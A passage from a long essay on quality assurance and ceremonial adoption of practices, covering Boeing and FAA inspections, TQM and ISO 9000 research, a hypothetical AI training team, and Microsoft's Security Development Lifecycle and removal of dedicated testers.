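Deming attacked inspection as the means of achieving quality, a use that loses its value once there are few bad units to remove. Inspection can also give someone other than the maker a reason to believe that the process still works, which is useful even in a year when every result is good. Deming did not object to that use, and his own control charts depend on continued measurement.

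Under its "stable" rule, Boeing judged inspections by the defects they found, although those inspections also supplied much of the evidence that a process was stable. Sampling can replace that evidence, but slowly. Suppose a process slips until 1% of its parts are defective, and an inspector who never makes a mistake checks one part in every 1,000. On average, the factory will make 100,000 parts, about 1,000 of them defective, before the inspector finds a bad one. Automatic measurements like those from the 787's ribbon could reveal a drift much sooner, if the mechanic takes them properly.

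Independent confirmation can make the maker less careful, a drawback its supporters tend to overlook. Gonzalez-Beltran complained that at Boeing "everybody is dependent on a second person to come around", and wanted mechanics to have the tools and the respect to confirm their own work. In its audit after the door-plug accident, the FAA found that a mechanic who could not take a required measurement because of the floor layout had marked the job complete anyway because it "gets checked at the final door check". The mechanic said that managers already knew about the problem, so the later check had probably made it easier for them to ignore it too.

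Mechanics do take less care when they know an inspector will check their work, but the effect would have to be very large to justify removing a good inspector. If inspectors catch 87% of defects, mechanics would have to make nearly eight times as many defects because of the inspections before more got through than with no inspector. Removing an inspector can make a mechanic more careful only if the mechanic knows the inspector is gone. According to IAM District 70, Boeing's mechanics were often unaware that their work no longer had a second check.

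A company can find out whether its own checks are good enough by comparing them with an outsider's. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks for some 737 MAXs and 787s. The certificate is the final approval for each new aircraft. After eight months of comparable findings, the FAA returned the job to Boeing in 2026 but continued its own inspections and audits. Boeing's staff presumably knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so the trial is better evidence of how well they check when watched than of how well they will check in five years.

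## Quality systems adopted in name only

People who check their work well under observation may stop once the observers leave. *Partial Quality Management* (Kolesar, 1995) describes a health care company whose products could kill customers if defective. The company spent heavily, perhaps millions of dollars, to train lower-level employees to solve quality problems in teams. A year later, an internal audit team found that almost nobody used the method. One factory had "dusted off" its quality process in the weeks before the visit, which fooled neither the auditors nor the employees. Senior managers did not react to the auditors' report.

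The training was part of total quality management (TQM), a programme many American companies used in the 1980s and 1990s to try to spread the ideas of Deming, Juran and Ishikawa to their whole workforce. ISO 9000, a family of international standards, became popular at about the same time. It requires a company to write down how it controls quality, and an outside auditor issues a certificate if the company is found to follow its own procedures. Both were supposed to make quality part of everyone's ordinary work. In many companies they led only to ceremonial adoption, in which a company takes on the visible form of a practice but daily work stays the same.

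### Why organisations adopt practices they do not use

The usual explanation comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), who argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their departments, programmes and procedures because the outside world considers them proper. A safety programme makes a company look responsible and makes it easier to answer a charge of negligence after an accident, whether or not the programme prevents any accidents.

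The procedures are often hard to follow because general rules don't fit every case. A curriculum written by the government may not suit the pupils in a particular school, and teaching it exactly would then make the lessons worse. But a school loses outside support if it refuses the curriculum or openly admits that nobody can teach from it. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations in this position tend to settle on what they called decoupling. The school keeps the curriculum on paper, leaves teachers alone in their classrooms and avoids measuring too closely what pupils learn. Inspection becomes a formality, since a thorough inspection would record the gap between the curriculum and the teaching.

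Decoupling can work in a school without anyone lying. The head assumes that the teachers are competent, the parents assume that the head would know if they were not, and the teachers quietly sort out problems among themselves. Meyer and Rowan called this a logic of confidence, and wrote that the good faith it produces is "in no way fraudulent". They took no position on whether decoupling does more harm than good, because people may work harder for an organisation that trusts them.

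Their theory predicts more decoupling where results are hard to judge. They put factories with routine methods and measurable output at one end of a scale, and schools, government offices and research and development units towards the other. But measurable output doesn't seem to give much protection against decoupling. In Kolesar's essay, the leaders of an aerospace firm announced a target of 3.2 defects per million in everything the company did, while the circuit boards that one division supplied to another were failing at nearly 150,000 per million.

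### Fraud, honest failure and adaptation

Suppose the largest customer of the steel pin plant described earlier insists on control charts. An operator counts the defective pins in each day's sample, plots the number and files the chart. One day the count is 31, which is a reason to look for a special cause, but the operator just plots it as usual and nobody checks the machine. This is ceremonial adoption, even though every count is accurate.

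If the operator invented the counts, it would be fraud, because the customer would be relying on false figures. If someone investigated every high count and replaced every worn blade, but the average stayed at 4% because the steel was poor, the charts would have failed despite being used properly. The plant would at least know to look for a common cause. A third plant might replace the charts with an automatic gauge that stops the machine when the pins drift. An auditor with a checklist could mark that plant down for having no charts, although it has adapted the practice and kept its purpose.

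Following a quality procedure only for show can easily turn into fraud. If the customer adds a box to the form for "cause investigated", the operator who files the chart with the count of 31 has to leave the box empty or sign for an investigation that never happened.

Poor results alone don't show that a firm adopted a programme in name only. Choi and Behling, two management researchers, collected several discouraging surveys from the early 1990s. Only a third of 500 American executives believed that TQM had made their firms more competitive. In a survey of electronics firms, 63% said that TQM had failed to reduce their defects by at least 10% after an average of almost two and a half years. McKinsey found that two-thirds of the programmes it examined had come to a halt because they did not produce the expected results.

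Some of these TQM programmes seem to have been real attempts that failed. A firm that reports disappointing defect figures has counted its defects and accepted the result, and a firm that only wanted to appear to use TQM would have had less reason to drop it when it didn't produce results. But a programme may also produce no results because nobody used it, and surveys of executives can't distinguish between these cases.

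### Early and late adopters among American hospitals

*Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) is the largest test of the idea that late adopters care more about appearances. It combined survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals to see what form of TQM each adopted and what it gained. Early adopters customised the practices and became more efficient. Later adopters gained legitimacy, meaning outside acceptance, from adopting the standard form.

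This fits Meyer and Rowan's account, but conforming to a standard programme is different from decoupling it from practice. A hospital that adopted late could copy the standard programme exactly and still have its nurses and doctors use every part of it. The gains in legitimacy explain why a hospital might be content to adopt the programme in form only, but the study is weaker evidence that the late adopters did so. The usual suspicion of local changes is also partly misplaced, because the hospitals that altered TQM most freely got more work done with it.

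Kennedy and Fiss (2009), who also studied TQM in American hospitals, disputed the division of adoption into an early stage driven by efficiency and a later one driven by legitimacy. In *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, they argued that the wish to perform better and the wish to look better go together. In their account, early adopters saw an opportunity to gain on both counts, while later adopters were trying to avoid losing on both.

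That seems more realistic. A hospital manager in 1993 who worried about falling behind the hospital across town probably worried about costs and reputation at once. If Kennedy and Fiss are right, an organisation's reasons for adopting a practice are weak evidence of whether anyone uses it, and finding out requires looking at the work.

### How success stories outrun the work

Zbaracki (1998), in *The rhetoric and reality of total quality management*, studied the work itself in five organisations, including businesses and government bodies. According to Talking About Organizations' *Rhetoric vs. Reality*, he picked them because they had little in common except TQM. He interviewed 9 to 16 people in each, read internal documents and watched what went on.

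Zbaracki found that managers heard success stories about TQM from other organisations and built their own programmes around them. They then selectively passed on what had gone well. These accounts became success stories for the next set of managers, so the public picture of TQM grew more and more optimistic.

Selection alone can badly distort the picture. Suppose 20 companies try a programme and it works in five. If only those five send speakers to conferences, a twenty-first company hears of five attempts and five successes, even though every speaker tells the truth. The managers Zbaracki studied also filtered accounts of what happened inside their own organisations, so even the five talks would leave out the departments where the programme had gone badly.

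The stories about TQM left out its statistical methods. AcaWiki's summary of the study, *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management*, lists ignorance of TQM and intimidation by its more technical elements among the forces that worked against real use. In some of the organisations, workers had little idea what TQM was. Repeating a story about teamwork is easier than calculating a control limit, and a manager who can't do the calculation is unlikely to notice that the staff aren't doing it either.

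Two of Kolesar's companies were at opposite ends of the cycle. The head of a forest products company started a TQM programme after hearing a speech by another chief executive. The chief executive of an information technology firm had become prominent enough to advise other companies, universities and the government on quality, but his own sales force could not understand the flowcharts and software that were supposed to define its part of the programme. Nobody felt able to admit this, so the sales staff filled in the forms that produced the quality figures and went on selling as before.

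Kolesar had worked closely with about a dozen companies, and he and his students had studied about 40, more or less directly. He thought these cases were typical but admitted he could not prove it, and suggested that researchers find out whether they were special or common in Deming's sense. Zbaracki's five organisations show how the gap opens but provide little evidence of how often it does, so they can't settle that question either.

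### What employees say away from the office

For *ISO 9000*, Boiral (2003) held almost 50 interviews with managers and employees away from their workplaces, because people whose jobs depend on a programme have reasons to praise it. Many were critical, and their support for the standard was often superficial. He sorted them into ceremonial integrators, quality enthusiasts and dissidents. The enthusiasts tended to talk like Zbaracki's managers, with an optimism the other two groups did not share.

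Boiral's three groups are types of people, so all three can work at the same company. The quality manager may have adopted ISO 9000 in practice while a colleague has not. An outsider who interviews only the manager in charge of the standard is likely to meet an enthusiast.

Boiral returned to the subject in *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (2012), which examines how companies prepare for and pass certification audits. He compared the certificate to a university degree and the audit to an examination. A company can update its records shortly before the auditor arrives, much as a student can cram for an exam, pass, and soon forget most of the material. The certificate is then good evidence only that the company could produce the right documents on that date.

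Audits can still be useful. The auditors at Kolesar's health care company were not fooled, perhaps because they worked there and knew what to look for.

### Evidence that quality systems work

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) tested the effects of ISO 9001, the standard in the ISO 9000 family that auditors certify companies against. It compared companies that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, the adopters' sales, employment, payrolls and average annual earnings all grew faster. This suggests that quality systems are not mostly ceremony, since ceremony should not improve results that depend on the work itself.

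These results are impressive, but nearly all of them are consistent with ceremonial adoption. Meyer and Rowan predicted that organisations with the approved structures would be more likely to survive, whether or not the structures improved their work. A certificate that gives a company access to new customers would raise sales and employment even if the company changed nothing about how it operates. Companies that expect to close within a year are also unlikely to start on certification, and matching can only partly correct for that.

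A supplier's reputation with customers is less likely to affect its injury rate. Levine and Toffel found that injury rates fell slightly at firms that adopted ISO 9001, but the total cost of injuries did not fall. The drop in injury rates is the clearest evidence that adoption changed work on the shop floor, but it is also the smallest effect. Injuries are a slightly unfair test, because ISO 9001 is a quality standard and was never mainly about safety.

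Studies of company performance are more informative here when they separate thorough adopters from the rest. Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Does Implementing an Effective TQM Program Actually Improve Operating Performance?*, used firms that had won quality awards as examples of effective TQM and found that their operating income grew more than that of comparable firms. However, judges may prefer companies that are already doing well. Kolesar also mentions prize-winners that later got into serious trouble.

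In *The Effects of Total Quality Management on Corporate Performance* (1998), Easton and Jarrell studied 108 firms that had adopted TQM and used interviews to judge how advanced each firm's system was. Accounting results and stock returns both improved, and they improved more at firms with more advanced systems. This is probably the best evidence against dismissing TQM as merely ceremonial. We would also expect this result if many other companies had adopted TQM in name only.

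An average benefit can hide many companies that adopted a programme in name only. Suppose a quarter of adopters put the programme into practice and raise their profits by 8%, while the rest change nothing and gain nothing. The average gain is 2%, which a large enough study will detect. But a customer who picks one of these companies at random has a three in four chance of getting one that changed nothing.

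### What keeps a practice attached to the work

Some standards do change what people do. *Making Standards Stick* (Sandholtz, 2012) compares a decoupled ISO 9000 drive with a standard that took hold. The failures Kolesar describes suggest several conditions that a practice needs, because it is fairly easy to see which one was missing in each company.

The sales force at the information technology firm did not understand what it was supposed to do, and the firm's culture made it impossible to say so. Either problem alone might have been fixable. A team that can complain about a procedure it does not understand will eventually get a simpler one.

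At the aerospace firm, the main trouble was that the division that made the circuit boards paid for the parts but not for the repairs. It bought cheap logic chips, most of which failed functional tests. Inspectors in the division that received the boards routinely replaced the chips with better ones before testing them, because that was cheaper. Each division began a statistical study of the boards without telling the other. No amount of training in statistics would have changed the first division's reason to buy cheap chips. If it had paid for the repairs, it would presumably have changed supplier without any programme.

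At other companies, cost and production targets undermined the quality programs. The health care company called quality its highest value but tied its factory managers' bonuses and careers to the cost of each unit. When a machine operator at the aerospace firm took a serious quality problem to her supervisor, the supervisor asked about the shipment date. At the forest products company, a newly trained quality engineer asked the chief executive what was the most important thing the engineers could do. "Keep that tonnage up," he said. The engineers took this to mean that the mills would keep skipping preventive maintenance to meet their daily quotas. At one mill, supervisors hid their problems from the manager at their daily morning meeting, even though a copy of Deming's fourteen points hung in the conference room.

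### Telling real adoption from ceremonial adoption

Since ceremonial adopters have the right documents, an outsider needs evidence that is expensive to produce for show. Five questions get at it.

1. Has work ever stopped, or changed course, because of the practice? Someone should be able to give a date and say what it cost.
2. Can the people who do the work explain the practice when their manager is out of the room?
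3. Do the records from an ordinary month look like those from the month before an audit?
4. What happened the last time the practice conflicted with a deadline?
5. If the team changed the practice, what problem was the change meant to solve?

A "no" to the first question is ambiguous, because a team whose work is excellent may never have had a reason to stop. A company can find out by planting a fault, for example by slipping 40 defective pins into a day's sample, and seeing whether anyone checks the machine.

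Suppose an AI company's training team has taken over a method that makes a model admit when it doesn't know an answer, and now reports that "safety is built in". The team applied the method to all 12 models it trained last year. Company rules allow a model to make up answers to at most 5% of questions that have no answer. Three models exceeded that limit, but the team lead signed an exception for each within a day, and all three were released on schedule. The written analyses for 10 of the 12 models date from the week before a quarterly review. When asked in private, seven of the team's nine engineers say they use the method because the launch form has a box for it.

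The practices described so far are ceremonial, but in March one engineer noticed that a new batch of training data was making a model bluff more often and threw the batch out, which delayed the team by four days. In June the same engineer replaced half the test questions because the old ones had leaked into the training data. Teams do these things when they have really adopted a method. Replacing the questions was a sensible adaptation, though someone using a checklist might have recorded it as a departure from procedure.

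The claim that "safety is built in" is therefore true of one engineer's work but not of the team's release decisions. The company would learn more if the safety group secretly disabled the method in one trial run while that engineer was on holiday. If the team still ticked the box on the launch form, the company would know that the method depends on one person who could leave at any time.

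## How Microsoft built security into every product team

By 2000 Microsoft had a small group of security specialists called the Secure Windows Initiative. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000) describes it as essentially a central consulting team for many products. Its members trained product teams and helped them review their designs and code. In a retrospective for Microsoft, Howard says this worked well but "simply wasn't scalable". Different teams kept asking the same basic questions, so he and his colleague David LeBlanc answered them in a book, *Writing Secure Code*, so that they could spend their own time on harder problems.

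In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, hit Microsoft products, and some customers began to reconsider using its web server. Late that year the team behind .NET, a platform for building software, stopped adding features and spent several weeks looking for security bugs. In December Howard explained security flaws to Bill Gates in a two-hour meeting and left him a copy of the book, which Gates read.

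### The memo and the halt

On 15 January 2002 Gates wrote to every employee that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. He said software should become as dependable as electricity or the telephone, and that when teams had to choose between a new feature and a security fix, "we need to choose security". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo but was unimpressed, noting that Gates had praised a change to Outlook that, in its view, Microsoft made only after years of public humiliation. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) welcomed the goal but warned that progress towards trustworthiness is harder to judge than progress on a list of features.

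The halt to Windows development made the memo hard to dismiss as talk. Steve Lipner, the company's director of security assurance, described the halt to Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. In the last week of January, about four specialists trained all 8,500 people who contributed to Windows, in ten sessions in a 950-seat room. From 1 February, those 8,500 people worked only on security. A database recorded which developer had signed off each file in Windows. By the end of March, the teams knew what they had to change, and they went back to normal development to finish the changes.

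*Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002) reports that the push cost over $100 million. Microsoft (2003) later gave larger figures for the halt, saying that it involved more than 11,000 engineers and lasted ten weeks. The teams behind Office, SQL Server, Exchange and other products each stopped for a month or two between March and July.

Lipner's group had planned the halt in Windows development in December and already had senior approval, so the memo didn't cause it. But Lipner thought security work in every development group "simply wouldn't have happened" without the wider initiative. Four trainers could teach 8,500 people in a week but could never have checked those people's code.

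A halt also means doing work in two months that belongs at different stages of a project. Microsoft therefore turned that work into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle, which it launched in July 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. The lifecycle became mandatory for software that handled personal data, ran in organisations or connected to a network. Howard told Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, that these criteria covered about 90% of products. A game for very young children could be exempt, as long as it didn't weaken the security of the computer it ran on.

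### Training, requirements and threat models

The central team wrote the yearly security courses, which typically took half a day. Microsoft tracked attendance up to the vice-president level. Training was one of the requirements for releasing a product, though nobody had a separate veto at the training stage.

When a project began, the product team asked for a security adviser, called a "security buddy", and wrote its security goals into its plans. The adviser reviewed the plans and set out the milestones and the conditions for finishing. If the project went off track, the adviser could warn its managers, but the product team still owned the plan.

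The product team then built threat models, one component at a time. It listed what an attacker might want and every way to reach it, estimated the risk of each attack, and chose countermeasures. The adviser had to review the models before the final pre-release review could begin.

Take a program that lets employees add a photograph to their company's staff directory. An attacker might want the home addresses in the directory or control of the server. The ways in are the upload page and the decoder, the code that turns a file into a picture. The team scores likelihood and damage from 1 to 3 and multiplies them:

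| Threat | Likelihood | Damage | Risk | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A malformed picture makes the decoder run an attacker's code | 2 | 3 | 6 | Run the decoder under an account that cannot read addresses, and test it with malformed files |
| An employee replaces a colleague's photograph by editing the number in the web address | 3 | 1 | 3 | Check that the person logged in owns the record |
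| Somebody fills the disk with enormous files | 1 | 2 | 2 | Limit the size of uploads |

The decoder should get most of the code review and testing. The team also notices that it accepts twelve picture formats, of which employees use two, and switches off the other ten. Flaws in the code for those ten can no longer hurt anyone, but they will never be counted as bugs found. Lipner and Howard say that bug counts understate the value of threat modelling largely for this reason, and their colleagues ranked it as the most important part of the lifecycle. Threat modelling still accounted for half of the bugs found in the Windows push.

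The adviser reads the threat model and asks what else opens the pictures. A nightly job does, using an administrator's account to make small copies of them. The team had left it out because another team wrote it. The product team knows its own component best, but an adviser who has seen twenty other threat models is more likely to ask that question.

### Code, tests and the final review

Developers had to stop using some old functions, a lesson Howard sums up in *Trustworthy Computing* as "Deprecate! Eliminate! Eradicate!" In the C programming language, for example, the function strcpy copies text into a space in memory without checking that it fits. If a program copies 40 characters into a space meant for 16, the rest overwrite whatever is stored next to it, and an attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to take over the program. The safer replacements require the developer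 to state the size of the space.

Automated tools looked for the mistakes that remained. PREfix scanned all of Windows every couple of weeks and flagged suspicious code for a person to check, while PREfast worked on one program at a time. Developers fixed what the tools found and reviewed each other's code, so during the 2002 halt the first person who could refuse to sign off a file was a developer. Under the lifecycle, the adviser also checked the tools' results before release.

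Product teams also did most of the testing. They used fuzzing, feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it breaks, and held another security push while customers were trying the beta version. Major releases went through penetration testing at the end, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would. Lipner and Howard did not regard penetration testing as a way to achieve security. If it found many bugs, the team was supposed to go back and fix the earlier steps of development as well as the bugs. Deming made a similar point about final inspection.

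Lipner and Howard described the central team's power in the Final Security Review only vaguely, but Microsoft's *Phase 5*, public guidance from 2012, is more specific. The adviser rechecked the threat models, the tool results and any security bugs that the team had postponed or rejected. The adviser certified the product if it met the requirements, and could grant or refuse an exception if it missed one. After a refusal, the team had to fix the problem or persuade higher management to overrule the adviser before it could release the product.

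An appeal required the adviser and the team to write a joint report on the risk and the business reason for accepting it. The report typically went to the executive in charge of the business unit and the one responsible for security across the company. The adviser could therefore stop a release only until an executive decided otherwise. This is weaker than the authority US law gives the quality unit in a medicines factory, but an executive who accepted a risk had read a description of it. A team that falsely claimed to have passed failed immediately, and the same executives were told. Microsoft cautions that the guidance isn't an exact account of its internal process.

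Product teams prepared for security incidents before release. A team without a maintenance group had to name three to five engineers, three to five marketing staff and one or two managers to call in an emergency, and someone had to be available at all hours. It also had to list any code that came from outside the team. After release, the Microsoft Security Response Center received reports of flaws and decided which ones needed fixing, and the central team investigated their causes. Because the product had already shipped, the specialists could no longer refuse its release and had to persuade the product team to put a fix ahead of its next feature.

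### What the vulnerability counts show

Lipner and Howard compared Windows 2000, which Microsoft built before the lifecycle, with Windows Server 2003, which went through most of it. Naraine reports 62 security bulletins for the older system and 24 for the newer one, a fall of 61%. Lipner and Howard say they counted bulletins from the year after each release. The web server in Windows Server 2003, which was off unless a customer installed it, had only one bulletin in two years. Across all Microsoft products, bulletins fell from 72 in 2002 to 45 in 2004.

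Bulletin counts are an imperfect measure of vulnerabilities because one bulletin can cover several. In one bulletin, Microsoft explains that it fixed several vulnerabilities with a single update because the changes were in related files. In 2003 the company also began releasing updates on a regular day, Patch Tuesday, which may have encouraged it to combine more of them. The severity comparison also has a weakness, because Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000 and rated the Windows 2000 bulletins afterwards.

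Even a perfect count of known vulnerabilities depends on how hard people look. If two systems each contain 100 flaws and outsiders find 62 in one and 24 in the other, the second is no better built. Here, uneven scrutiny may well make the older system look better than it was, because the worms of 2001 probably drew more researchers to Windows. A better test is to attack each version with the same effort. Lipner later cited fuzzing by an independent researcher, Dan Kaminsky, which showed a significant reduction in the vulnerabilities it found.

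I would be surprised if none of the improvement was real.

The cause is much harder to establish. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft also carried out the $100 million halt, redesigned the web server, used a safer compiler setting, and switched off or restricted more than 20 services by default. The central team grew over the same period. The counts therefore support the whole package, including the specialists, but are little evidence of what product teams would have achieved without them. Lipner and Howard themselves thought it premature to make conclusive claims.

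### The 2014 breakup

In September 2014 Microsoft cut 2,100 jobs, part of a planned 18,000, and broke up its Trustworthy Computing group. *Microsoft reorgs its Trustworthy Computing group; cuts some staff*, a report by the journalist Mary Jo Foley carried by MacSurfer, says that the group's engineers went to the Cloud and Enterprise division and its policy staff to Legal and Corporate Affairs. An undisclosed number lost their jobs, and a spokesperson would not say how big the group had been. Microsoft was also removing many of its dedicated software testers that year.

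Scott Charney, who led the group, defended its breakup in Microsoft's *Looking Forward* and called himself "the architect of these changes". His team would keep its company-wide responsibility for the lifecycle and sit closer to the engineers building the cloud business. He argued that a process designed for boxed software with a three-year cycle no longer suited the company. Simple arithmetic supports this. A six-week review takes up about 4% of a three-year schedule, but a service updated three times a day would have 126 updates waiting by the end of the review. Martin and Bass point out in *Microsoft, beset by hacks, grapples with problem years in the making* that the 2002 halt also depended on slow releases.

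Budd, who had spent ten years in the Security Response Center, argued instead in GeekWire that power at Microsoft came from revenue, and that Trustworthy Computing had none. The security engineers had belonged to the Windows group until about 2008, and he thought they got more done there than afterwards. By his account, the lifecycle's early successes came before the specialists had a large separate group.

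Critics worried about losing an independent voice for security. *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* (Lemos, 2014) reports concern among security experts that the company was playing down security. Kai Roer, a consultant, told Help Net Security (*Microsoft kills off its Trustworthy Computing Group*, 2014) that shutting down an initiative like Trustworthy Computing "is never a good thing", although he would welcome the move if the work really went into the products. A security specialist inside a product division has to object to releases that the division's own managers want.

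Later testimony partly supports the critics. Former staff told ProPublica that the Security Response Center had once seen itself as the "conscience of the company" but lost influence. Product managers' pay depended on new features, and the pressure to add them was worst in the cloud business. One employee, Andrew Harris, warned for years about a flaw that let intruders pose as legitimate users. He says a product manager told him rejecting his temporary fix was "a business decision, not a technical one". Russian hackers later used the flaw in the SolarWinds attack. Microsoft said its assessment of the flaw had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus.

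ProPublica does not attribute the loss of influence to the breakup, and the response centre turned Harris away before the product team did. More independent specialists might have made the same mistake. But his case fits poorly with Budd's argument, because the engineers had moved closer to revenue and business interests still came first. Belonging to a powerful division helps security specialists only if its managers also prioritize security. Gates told managers to do so in 2002, and Nadella (2024) had to repeat the instruction in *Prioritizing security above all else*, after an intrusion in summer 2023.

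### What moved and what stayed

Under Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, product teams took on security work while a central group remained in place. The 2014 breakup of the Trustworthy Computing group was mostly a change in reporting lines, combined with job cuts, though headlines described it as abolition. Scott Charney, who led the group, spoke of embedding, but he meant only joining a division.

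| | Under the lifecycle, from 2004 | After the 2014 breakup |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Product teams used the methods and tools; the central team maintained them | Charney's team still ran the lifecycle, from inside Cloud and Enterprise |
| Labour | Mostly moved to product teams; specialists kept the final review | No announced change |
| Expertise | Training spread the basics; the deeper knowledge stayed central | Split between two divisions, with some lost to job cuts |
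| Budget | Product teams paid for their own security work; the central team grew | Fewer specialist jobs; the amount of money was not public |
| Release authority | Advisers could refuse approval; executives could overrule them | No announced change to the rule, but the advisers' managers now sat in a product division |

Some of Microsoft's security experts had already left. Brad Hill, a security technologist at eBay, wrote in a post quoted in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shutting Down Trustworthy Computing Unit* that veterans of the unit were leading security at Google, Facebook, Adobe and dozens of other companies.

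Release authority changed even though the written rule could stay the same. An appeal over a Windows release would still have involved executives from different divisions, but in an appeal over a cloud product, the executive who wanted to ship and the head of the security team could both have answered to the head of Cloud and Enterprise.

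## Microsoft's removal of dedicated software testers

In July 2014, two months before it broke up its Trustworthy Computing group, Microsoft began laying off many of its dedicated software testers and moving others into developers' jobs. It made developers responsible for testing their own code and abolished the testers' main job title. The security specialists, by contrast, kept their company-wide process.

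### What testers did

In the 1990s, each Microsoft tester worked alongside particular developers, as Cusumano and Smith describe in *Beyond the Waterfall* (1995). Testers reviewed a feature's specification while it was still changing, warned if the feature would be hard to test, and later tried the product as an average user would. They also depended on automation, because teams typically changed half of a product's existing code for each release, and rechecking the old features by hand every time would have taken too long.

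Microsoft called the people who automated this work software development engineers in test, or SDETs. They were programmers who wrote test code instead of the code that customers ran, as Gergely explains in *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)*. His team, which built Skype for the Xbox in 2012, had 12 developers, six SDETs and an SDET lead. The SDETs checked finished features by hand and wrote the tests that ran several parts of the program together. At planning meetings they raised unusual cases that the developers had not considered. The only tests the developers wrote were unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, and some developers thought the SDETs should write those too.

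Gergely says that two developers to each SDET was common across Microsoft, which would make a third of these engineers testers. Business Insider's *One of Satya Nadella's key changes at Microsoft could be backfiring* puts the old ratio at about one to one. The ratio may well have differed between divisions. Both figures fall within the range that *A Survey of Software Engineering Practices in Turkey (extended version)* (2014) reports for two leading technology companies, from one tester per developer to one for every three.

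The Windows testers also had some authority over what went into the product. In gHacks' *Former Microsoft Employee explains why bugs in Windows updates increased*, a former tester named Berg says they ran tests in a lab on real computers with many combinations of processors, sound cards and video cards. If new code passed, the testers approved it for Windows.

### Combined engineering

Microsoft had cut testers before 2014. BetaNews' *Microsoft Lays Off 62 Windows Testers* (2005) mentions that the company had also cut 93 test positions from its Windows Server division the previous September. Tester remained a separate job after those cuts, until the 2014 change, often called combined engineering, merged the developer and tester roles into one.

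Microsoft followed the model of Bing, its search engine, where developers had taken over the automated tests while a separate quality group kept trying the product as users would. Miller, who worked at Bing, told InfoQ that automated tests still ran on every change before release, and that a failed test blocked the change.

Satya Nadella, who became chief executive in February 2014, told Bass that with cloud methods of building software, it often made sense for developers to test and fix bugs themselves (*Microsoft to Announce Job Cuts as Soon as This Week*, 2014). Nadella had already worked on modernising engineering at Bing. Mary Jo Foley reported that the aim for Windows was to replace planning, development and testing cycles of two to three years with a process closer to a start-up's (MacSurfer, *Beyond 12,500 former Nokia employees, who else is Microsoft laying off?*). Terry Myerson,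 the head of the Windows group, told his staff in a memo that Microsoft was "changing the ratio of people working across disciplines" (Softpedia, *Terry Myerson, head of the OS group, sent a letter*, 2014).

Microsoft didn't say how many testers lost their jobs. Of the 18,000 people laid off, 12,500 were former Nokia employees, and the other 5,500 worked in almost every group in the company, from legal to Xbox.

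The argument that removing testers would speed up development rested largely on the delay in handing code over. On Gergely's teams, a tester would pick up a finished feature a day or two later, find a bug and send it back to the developer, who would fix it and hand the feature over again. If each handover takes two days and a feature needs three of them, the team spends six days waiting. Like a long security review, that delay is tolerable only when releases are far apart.

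Gergely's next team, Skype for Web, merged the two roles in early 2014, before the company did so officially. He thought the team became much more productive, and its members stopped arguing about whether to fix bugs that testers found. But the team kept its three SDETs, who still mostly did testing. When Gergely paired with one of them to build a feature, the SDET noticed cases he had missed. His experience is good evidence for merging the roles, but little evidence for laying off skilled testers.

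Microsoft's internal IT department also got faster. It used to take three months to deliver a new feature and could now deliver an urgent one in two weeks, according to Microsoft's *Moving to modern engineering* (2016). But most of its teams were only partway through merging their roles, because engineers had to learn a new job while still doing the old one. Some of the speedup must have come from other changes, such as smaller releases and more automation.

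### A rebuilt set of tests

The most detailed account of Microsoft merging its tester and developer jobs is Brian Harry's *How we approach testing VSTS to enable continuous delivery* (2017). Harry ran Visual Studio Team Services, an online service for programmers, where testers had written tens of thousands of tests for the developers' code. Running them all took most of a day. Working out which failures were real took many more hours, and repairing the tests that a legitimate change had broken took days or weeks. In about 2015 the group merged the two jobs and set out to replace every test. By 2017 it had about 45,300 tests, mostly small and fast, and ran the set about 450 times a day.

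The tests also needed maintenance. A program repeatedly reran them on code that had already passed. When a test failed, the program disabled it and filed a bug. Over a few months, engineers fixed 170 of these bugs, in an average of 3.75 days each. A small share of the unreliable tests had found real faults in the product.

Testers could presumably have written faster tests without a merger. Harry answered that developers had little motivation to make their code easy to test while somebody else did the testing. This seems right and is probably the best argument for combined engineering. He also acknowledged that the old model had let the company see and control how much it invested in testing, and had given testers a career in which to build expertise. After more than two years of what he called a massive investment, he wrote that the group was starting to see better quality, but he did not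 say how many faults reached customers.

### Windows after the change

Windows was a harder case than a web service because it has to run on computers that Microsoft doesn't control. Berg says that Microsoft laid off almost the entire Windows test team and moved most testing from real hardware to virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Business Insider relayed a complaint from Petri, a technology site, that Microsoft's products now felt unfinished and that the first big update to Windows 10 was full of bugs. Petri objected more to the speed of the change than to making developers responsible for their code.

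Microsoft defended its approach in *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018). Developers had taken over basic functional testing, while separate teams still checked that the whole system worked. The company also used external test labs. But Windows 10 ran on 700 million devices with 16 million combinations of hardware and drivers, more than any lab could hold, so Microsoft relied heavily on data from the devices themselves. Volunteers called Windows Insiders ran unfinished versions and reported problems. Microsoft then offered each finished update to a small share of users and widened the release if it saw no problems.

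By Microsoft's own measures, this was working. Calls and chats to customer service had fallen steadily for three years while the number of Windows 10 machines grew, and users rated the April 2018 update higher than any other version of Windows 10. But these figures describe the typical customer's experience, and a fault that ruins one computer in 10,000 would hardly change them.

### The update that deleted files

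In October 2018 Microsoft released an update with a fault of that kind. Windows lets people redirect a standard folder, such as Documents, to another location, perhaps because the main drive is full. Files already in the old folder stay there unless the user moves them. After the previous update, some users had complained about empty duplicate folders, so Microsoft added code to remove them. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains that this code, combined with another change to the update process, deleted the old folders and their contents.

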